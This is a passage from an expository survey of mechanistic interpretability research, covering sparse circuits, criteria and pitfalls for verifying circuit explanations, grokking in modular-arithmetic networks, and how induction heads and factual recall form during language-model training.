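One task was to close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit began in the first layer, where one neuron activated on either kind of mark and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as its value, to copy the type of mark to the end of the string. The researchers could trace the whole mechanism through individual weights, without training a dictionary or grouping latents by hand.

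Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models with the same ability. For a model of a given size, sparser weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse training is too inefficient for anyone to build a leading model this way, and a sparse model's circuits may not match those of an ordinary one. The team therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. In early experiments, they changed a concept in the sparse model and carried the change over to the ordinary one. These maps are approximations too, so they reintroduce errors that analyzing neurons directly avoids.

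## Whether a circuit explanation can be verified

Researchers can build a circuit from heads, latents or neurons, but for a trained language model they have no known correct circuit to compare it with. They mostly test the circuit by intervening on the model, and several different explanations can pass the same test.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues used three criteria to judge their circuit for choosing the right name in GPT-2 small. Let F(C) be the model's score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C, and let F(M) be the full model's score.

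- C is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
- C is complete if the two scores stay close after the same damage to both. For every subset K of C, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
- C is minimal if every component matters. For each one there should be some K such that, with K already gone, removing the component as well changes the circuit's score a lot.

Suppose a model scores 4 if at least one of two heads, A and B, is working, and 0 if neither is. A third head, D, has no effect.

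| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, it scores 4 | No: without A, the circuit scores 0 and the model 4 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: with A gone, removing B matters |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: D never matters |

GPT-2 small has backup heads that partly take over when the main heads are removed. A circuit that leaves out the backup heads can look perfectly faithful and still be incomplete. Completeness is also hard to check fully, because the test removes subsets of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the model and compares the results. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and researchers can test only a few of them.

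### How the ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices: the size of the units, whether to ablate units or the connections between them, what to replace them with, at which tokens, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made the same six choices.

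Small differences in how a circuit is tested can make the test much easier to pass. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between attention heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection among the circuit's heads intact, including those outside the circuit. Restoring clean activations inside a circuit during a corrupted run has a similar weakness, because the clean signal can travel along connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that scores were highly sensitive to such choices, and concluded that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

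The choice of replacement activations also matters when searching for a circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for circuits that attribution patching found in GPT-2 small. All the circuits were tested by swapping in activations from a second prompt. The average distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.03 for circuits found with the same kind of swap, 0.29 for circuits found with average activations, and 0.75 for random circuits.

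### Matching an algorithm to a network

A faithful circuit shows which parts matter but not what they compute. Causal abstraction tests claims about the computation. Researchers write down an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether the same intervention has the same effect on both.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (P), then whether the second does (Q), and then compares P with Q.

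For "circle circle, star moon", P is yes and Q is no, so the algorithm answers no. For "sun moon, star star", P is no. Copying this P into the first run makes both variables no, which changes the algorithm's answer to yes. If part of the network stores P, copying that part's activation from the second run into the first should also change the network's answer to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

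In an earlier study of a network trained on this task, no group of neurons passed the test. The test succeeded after the researchers rotated the space of activations with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back.

### Alignments that fit anything

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

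The alignment can then work like a lookup table. Because each input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. In that case, the map performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models, using a task where the model must choose the right name. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights and also fitted the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. But maps that exist in theory can be hard to learn. On the task with two pairs, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed around 50%.

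Two of their results suggest how to make the test informative again. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own as the model trained. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

Geiger and colleagues reply that even a strange alignment gives a kind of control, since it specifies how to change the network to get each result. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in this minimal sense. But people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases, and Geiger and colleagues argue that the alignment must then use representations that the network itself uses. For example, if a network really compares pairs, it should be able to compare arrows as well as shapes. Restricting the alignment to linear maps is one way to aim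 for such representations, though some networks may need a different restriction.

### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps are not completely safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an alignment can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output.

Suppose one coordinate of a model's activations, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the model never uses it. Another coordinate, n, makes the verb plural when it is above 0. The two sentences have activations (g, n) of (−1, −0.4) and (1, −0.4), so both get a singular verb. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and copy the coordinate (g + n)/√2 from the woman's sentence into the man's, the man's activation becomes (0, 0.6) and the verb turns plural. This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

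The researchers found a false match like this in Pythia 1B, and a more plausible one in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama correctly answers 91 for 27 + 64. If it stores whether to carry a one, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but adding a linear map on just two coordinates made swaps like this work.

Llama can apparently add without those two dimensions. Removing them lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is not conclusive, because other parts of the model might have compensated. But the researchers could also link the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying. This suggests that the map created the link.

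### Counting explanations in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

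The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also started with two of 56 candidate algorithms and looked for where each fitted in the network. Both fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 places.

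As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts don't carry over directly to language models. XOR is a very simple task with only four basic inputs, and many of the circuits overlap. The 85 circuits were also tested only on whether they gave the right answers by themselves. A completeness test might have ruled out many of them, though it would not affect the 159 alignments, which had already passed a test by intervention. The problem isn't confined to XOR, however, because the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from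 ones.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions is not enough to determine where each variable is located in the network.

Some evidence suggests that the smallest circuit in a language model can be unique. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined how many heads GPT-2 small and five models with the same design need to choose the right name. GPT-2 small needed three. The other five, which differed from one another only in their seed, each needed two. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so similar accuracy didn't imply circuits of the same size. In each of the five models, exactly one pair out of all 144 heads was enough, but this doesn't settle what the heads compute.

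### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can check an explanation against a known circuit if they build that circuit into the network themselves. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every part has a known job. The compiled weights look quite unlike those that training produces. As a compromise, InterpBench trains small transformers with ordinary gradient descent but adds an objective that makes them follow a chosen circuit.

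Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, combined a known circuit with tests on ordinary language models. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables such as the carry. In the circuit track, a circuit's faithfulness is

(score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of model − score of empty circuit)

The benchmark computes this for circuits containing 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections and averages the distance from 1. The table gives results Arad and colleagues published in November 2025. Lower is better except for the known circuit, where higher is better.

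| Method | Known circuit | Right name, GPT-2 small | Right name, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching, second prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
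| Filtering out unstable connections | not tested | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The best methods come very close to the full model on the familiar task with names. But the method that did best there, which filters out connections whose effect changes sign between samples, did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama. Using average activations was better than using a second prompt for recovering the known circuit in an artificial network, but worse in all three tests on ordinary models. One artificial network isn't enough to tell which kind of test is the better guide.

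MIB's second circuit score rewards strong performance, so a circuit can score higher than the model it is supposed to explain. The best result for GPT-2 small was 2.43, where the full model would score 1. A circuit can exceed 1 by leaving out the negative name movers, for example. Such a circuit may be useful for improving performance, but it describes GPT-2 poorly.

Mueller and colleagues found that DAS worked best for finding variables and that SAE latents were no better than the untransformed activations. Arad and colleagues report large gains from non-linear methods in the later competition. Such maps can fit almost anything, so results on new inputs matter more for them than for rotations. The benchmark does keep some test data private, including names that don't appear in the public examples.

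### Five kinds of evidence

No single score covers all of this, so Barez and colleagues propose reporting five:

| Dimension | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a component's estimated importance matches the effect of intervening on it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers |
| Stability | Whether the result survives new seeds, settings and paraphrases |
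| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people predict the model or fix its errors better with the explanation |

"Completeness" means something different here from what Wang and colleagues meant. In this framework, the necessity test exposes a missing backup head. Necessity is 1 minus the share of the score that remains after ablating the circuit, and sufficiency is the share that the circuit achieves alone. In the example with two redundant heads, A alone has a sufficiency of 4/4 = 1 but a necessity of 1 − 4/4 = 0. A and B together score 1 on both.

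Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing each circuit with random circuits of the same size. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary and that studies with human participants are expensive. None of the five scores directly measures whether a rival explanation would do equally well, so researchers would still have to look for such explanations.

### Predicting and changing behaviour

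Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Whether that is good enough depends on what they want to do. The false carry variable can be used to change Llama's answers by ten, but deleting it would not stop Llama from carrying. Similarly, if the known circuit for a dangerous ability is head A, deleting it would not remove the ability if head B can also produce it.

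For prediction, the choice between rival explanations matters when they give different predictions for an untested case. In the XOR network, every candidate algorithm gives the same answers on the four basic inputs, but the candidates could still give different predictions about what happens if someone damages the network or trains it further. A language model will also receive inputs that nobody has tried, and a wrong explanation can fail on those even if the model hasn't changed. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency. Researchers with two explanations that fit equally well can test an input or intervention for which the explanations give different predictions.

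## Controlled studies of learning in small networks

Researchers can follow a mechanism through training most closely in small networks trained on arithmetic, because they have worked out almost exactly how some of these networks get their answers.

### Grokking

In arithmetic modulo 7, numbers wrap around after 6, so 3 + 6 = 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations like this one. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn what the symbols meant only from the equations. They trained each network on some of the equations in a table and tested it on the rest.

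Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the test equations, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. Training and test accuracy rose more closely together with more data, but the delay before the network generalised grew quickly as the training set shrank. For one table, when the network was training on 25 to 30% of the equations, removing another 1% made the median delay 40 to 50% longer. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

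### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating, much as moving three hours past 10 o'clock on a clock face gives 1 o'clock.

Let P be the modulus, let k be a whole number called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/P. The network then adds a and b in four steps:

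1. The embedding turns a into the two numbers cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these numbers together to get cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) in a similar way.
3. The output weights combine the results to give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these scores for several frequencies.

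Attention heads can help with the multiplication because they multiply values by attention weights, and here both depend on the inputs.

To see why the network needs several frequencies, take modulus 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The right answer is 2.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
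| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. Using all three frequencies gives the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

The problem is worse with a larger modulus. With modulus 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

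The network has so few possible inputs that Nanda and colleagues could check their account on all of them, which nobody can do for a language model. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much higher, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The sines and cosines of the five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the MLP's activations, and removing these directions made the network do worse than random guessing.

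### Watching the algorithm form

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures that they could apply to earlier checkpoints:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits. It falls as the circular algorithm becomes able to give the right answers by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the researchers remove only the five key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for answers it had previously memorised.

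Memorised answers should involve many frequencies, so removing five of them does little damage. The two measures revealed three phases. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
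| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the training and test loss barely change while the network builds the algorithm it will eventually use. Its test answers stay poor because the memorised solution still interferes with them, and they improve suddenly once the network removes that solution.

Weight decay, the part of the training rule that shrinks every weight, seems to cause this removal. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, it shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that the gradient doesn't restore halves in about 700 steps. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and then dropped sharply during cleanup.

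Four more runs with different seeds went through the same phases. All five finished memorising at around 1,400 epochs, but the later phases came at different times. The runs also settled on different frequencies.

The measures are limited because researchers learn the key frequencies only from the finished network. To get around this, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest. But even when researchers can see an algorithm forming, they can't yet predict when the test loss will drop.

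The right measure also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure of how few frequencies dominate the weights tracks grokking well for addition. For multiplication, measuring whether the weights favour sines or cosines was more useful. The local learning coefficient, which researchers also use on language models, is more general because it doesn't require knowing the algorithm.

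### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms, which complicates the case for universality. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza, which they found in transformers whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant value.

Both algorithms start by placing a and b on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which requires only addition. For any given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The score for c is then roughly

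|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first factor makes the Pizza unreliable when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

With modulus 7, the numbers 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle at frequency 1, so the right answer scores only 0.22 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.14. The two numbers are closer together at frequencies 2 and 3, where the right answer scores 0.90 and 0.62. Adding all three frequencies gives the right answer 1.75 and the best wrong answer 0.22. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained network, which got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

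They also trained networks with attention partway between constant and normal. As they increased the share of normal attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, most of which the researchers left for later study.

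Later work disputes the contrast between Clock and Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied hundreds of trained networks and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. Before the ReLU, each neuron's input is roughly

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ set where each wave peaks. If φ = ψ for every neuron, the whole group depends on only two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, multiplied by two.

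The phases were nearly equal with both constant and normal attention. Even the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published contained the Pizza's midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A different arrangement appeared only when they gave the network its two inputs side by side instead of adding or mixing them first. The midpoints are a simplified version of that arrangement.

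This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network represent the inputs in the same way, but weaker evidence that everything after that is the same. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between a and b. The values for their example networks were 0.17 and 0.85.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the similarity more abstractly. It argues that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, a method from number theory that identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. In Marr's terms, networks can match at this level of description and still differ in the steps they use.

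### Competition between two circuits

Nanda and colleagues' phases describe what happens during grokking but don't fully explain why a network would abandon a solution that already gives perfect training accuracy. According to Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, the network contains two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Training with weight decay minimises

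prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α is the strength of the weight decay. Larger weights make the network more confident, which lowers the prediction loss on examples it already gets right, but they also raise the second term. A circuit is more efficient if it can produce the same logits with smaller weights. Once both circuits exist, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

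Grokking then requires that the network have both a circuit that generalises and one that doesn't, and that the generalising circuit be more efficient but take longer to learn. In a simple simulation that met these conditions, Varma and colleagues reproduced the usual delay before the test loss falls. When both circuits were learned at the same speed, the test loss fell immediately, and when the generalising circuit was less efficient, it never fell.

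The generalising circuit is more efficient only when the dataset is large enough. Memorising adds to the total of squared weights with each extra example, while a general rule needs the same total however many examples there are. If memorising takes 0.5 units of squared weights per example and the general rule takes 500 units in total, memorising needs less below 1,000 examples and the rule needs less above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

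They used the theory to make four predictions about addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** Memorising should take larger weights as the dataset grows, while the general rule should not. To get networks that could only memorise, the researchers trained them on random answers. The results matched the prediction, although efficiency varied a lot between seeds.
- **Ungrokking.** If a network has already generalised, further training on a dataset below the critical size should make it go back to memorising. It did, and test accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero once the dataset was small enough.
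- **Weight decay.** Changing α changes the price of both circuits equally, so it shouldn't affect which one wins. The test accuracy after ungrokking was almost identical at every strength the researchers tried.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might keep a mixture of both circuits and reach only middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did this, including one that reached 83%.

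Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results, because the theory predicted it before anyone had reported it. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, because the theory is also consistent with one circuit dominating completely.

One of Nanda and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the third prediction. With modulus 53, their networks didn't generalise at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. Stronger weight decay also speeds up grokking, though, so the networks with a weight decay of 1 may just have needed longer training.

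A bigger problem is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the original example of division modulo 97. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits. They also can't explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

Other researchers found grokking in different settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues attribute the delay in the non-arithmetic tasks to very large starting weights, which weight decay takes a long time to shrink. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, a simple statistical method with no layers. They suggest that it may be possible in any model whose training trades off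 error against complexity. If so, competition between circuits may be one version of a more general process.

### Why learning comes in steps

In grokking, test performance improves later than training performance, but training loss can also fall in sudden steps. The clearest explanation comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. A single matrix could compute the same output, but the layers change how the network learns because their weights multiply each other.

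Suppose the data contain a pattern of strength s, such as a group of inputs that reliably goes with a certain output. The network represents the pattern with one weight in each of two layers, u and v. Their product p = uv should grow from nearly zero to s, and the loss is ½(s − p)². If u and v start out equal and the training steps are very small, p grows at the rate

2p(s − p)

While p is tiny, this is about 2sp. The growth is exponential, but it starts from almost nothing, so for a long time there is hardly any visible change. Solving the equation shows that p reaches half of s at time

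ln(s/p₀ − 1) / 2s

where p₀ is the starting value. The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

With two patterns of strengths 3 and 1, and p₀ equal to one millionth for both, the halfway times are about 2.5 and 6.9:

| Time | Strength-3 pattern, p | Strength-1 pattern, p | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
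| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss drops twice, with a plateau in between. On each plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero even though the loss could still fall in some direction. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2022) call this movement between plateaus "saddle-to-saddle dynamics".

Simon and colleagues credit Saxe and colleagues (2014) with first showing that deep linear networks learn stronger patterns before weaker ones. The exact solution for how these networks learn requires carefully chosen starting weights and simplified data. Smaller starting weights, more layers and weight decay all make the networks more likely to learn in this order. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

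If a network's output starts out on a large scale, small changes to each weight can change the output a lot, so the network can fit its data while its internal activations stay almost the same. Researchers call this "lazy" training, and it produces no new features.

Theory has begun to cover networks that can do modular addition, which deep linear networks can't. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks and attributes the particular frequencies they use to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage. This would explain why Nanda and colleagues' five runs ended up with different frequencies. The paper also aims to explain the whole course of grokking, from memorisation to generalisation. Simon and colleagues consider such models promising, but note that each captures only part of how nonlinear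 networks learn and that no theory yet unites them.

### Differences from language-model pretraining

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on about 3,800 sums, repeating each one 40,000 times. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, usually using most of the text only once or a few times. Memorising a passage does little to lower training loss if the passage never comes up again, so training and test loss are less likely to diverge. Passages that appear many times in the training data could be an exception.

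Grokking disappears when there is enough training data. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 60% or more of the sums modulo 113, it generalised immediately. They also trained a network on five-digit addition, with new sums at every step. Its training and test loss fell together in several stages as it learned different digits of the answer. When they limited the training data to 700 examples, the network grokked.

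They got the same result when they trained a two-layer network to continue repeated sequences, the task that induction heads perform. With new sequences at every step, the loss fell abruptly as the heads formed, but no gap appeared between training and test. The gap appeared when they trained the network on 512 fixed sequences instead. A sudden change during language-model training can therefore happen without grokking.

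The role of weight decay may not carry over to language models either. Nanda and colleagues used a weight decay of 1, while GPT-3 was trained with 0.1 and a much lower learning rate. Language models are also subject to other constraints, such as limited space in their activations. Efficiency is harder to define for them too, because Varma and colleagues' definition compares circuits that each get every training example right, and no circuit in a language model does that.

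Varma and colleagues also point out that their explanation relies on a wide gap between two kinds of solution, with no intermediate solutions. A language model needs many circuits for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these circuits probably differ widely in how fast they form and how efficient they are. Many small transitions could then add up to a smooth loss curve.

The algorithm seems to carry over to language models better than the account of how it forms. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found a version of the Clock in GPT-J, an open language model. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads restored more than 80% of the effect of patching all of them. The study suggests that circular representations may help because they tolerate small errors.

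## Observing language models during training

Large language models are too expensive to train repeatedly, so researchers mostly study their development from the saved checkpoints of a single run. The most widely used checkpoints come from the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens and produced 154 checkpoints, most about two billion tokens apart.

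### When induction heads form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training to find out when the models start to benefit from earlier text. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th. If a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, its score is −0.4, which means that with 450 more tokens of context the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times the probability (e^0.4).

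In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it, formed in the same period. The overall loss also briefly fell faster, which appears as a small bump in an otherwise steadily flattening curve. For the largest models, all of this happened in the first 1 or 2% of training.

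The models' mistakes fit the explanation. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they got much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A mechanism that copies earlier sequences should make this mistake.

Olsson and colleagues are cautious about claiming causation. They had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous. The models might also have learned something more general at this point, such as how to pass information from one layer to the next, that made several mechanisms possible. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning, but they did not run this test on their largest models.

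The mechanism can also change after the window while the score stays constant. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) in which some induction heads later turned into "function vector" heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. These heads came to matter more for learning from examples.

The transition may also be less sudden inside the model than it looks from outside. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer whose loss dropped abruptly to nearly zero as induction circuits formed. According to Barez and colleagues, many heads in such controlled settings gradually develop induction behaviour, and their combined effect produces the sharp drop.

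### Changing heads and a stable algorithm

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues checked whether a circuit found in a finished model also describes the model earlier in training. They tracked four simple tasks in Pythia models, including choosing the right name and completing a year. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they also looked for the smallest circuit at each checkpoint that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

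Models of very different sizes learned each task after about the same number of tokens, and beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. The attention heads that perform a task may set this limit. For example, name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned to choose the right name or just before.

Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer gained it, and the model's performance hardly changed.

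To see whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each step of the name circuit mattered at different checkpoints. The steps stayed fairly stable in importance, generally accounting for more than 50% of the effect of all the heads that could have contributed, and more than 70% for the heads that write the answer. Because the researchers took these steps from the finished circuit, the test shows that the known algorithm kept working but could miss a second one developing alongside it. All the models also came from one family, and the tasks were simple enough for small models. Even on these simple tasks, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably late in training.

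Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that individual neurons are the wrong level at which to describe a model's functions if a neuron's role can change. In Marr's terms, the algorithm was more stable than its implementation.

### A plateau before facts appear

Induction heads work without stored knowledge about the world, but factual recall depends on it. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including birthplace, employer and university. The researchers varied the wording of the biographies and tested the model on sentences it had not seen, so the test measured recall of the facts rather than of memorised text.

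The model first learned how common each answer was. If 100 single-token birthplaces were equally common, for example, a model that had learned only their frequencies would give each a probability of 1%, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. The loss then stayed at this kind of baseline for a long time before the model began to connect people with their attributes. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which suggests that a model has to train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the attributes belong to that person.

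During the plateau, the attention heads were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues saved attention patterns from different stages of one training run and imposed them on a new model as it trained. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the original plateau. With patterns from very early in training, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model, probably because the early heads attended to the type of attribute and largely ignored the name.

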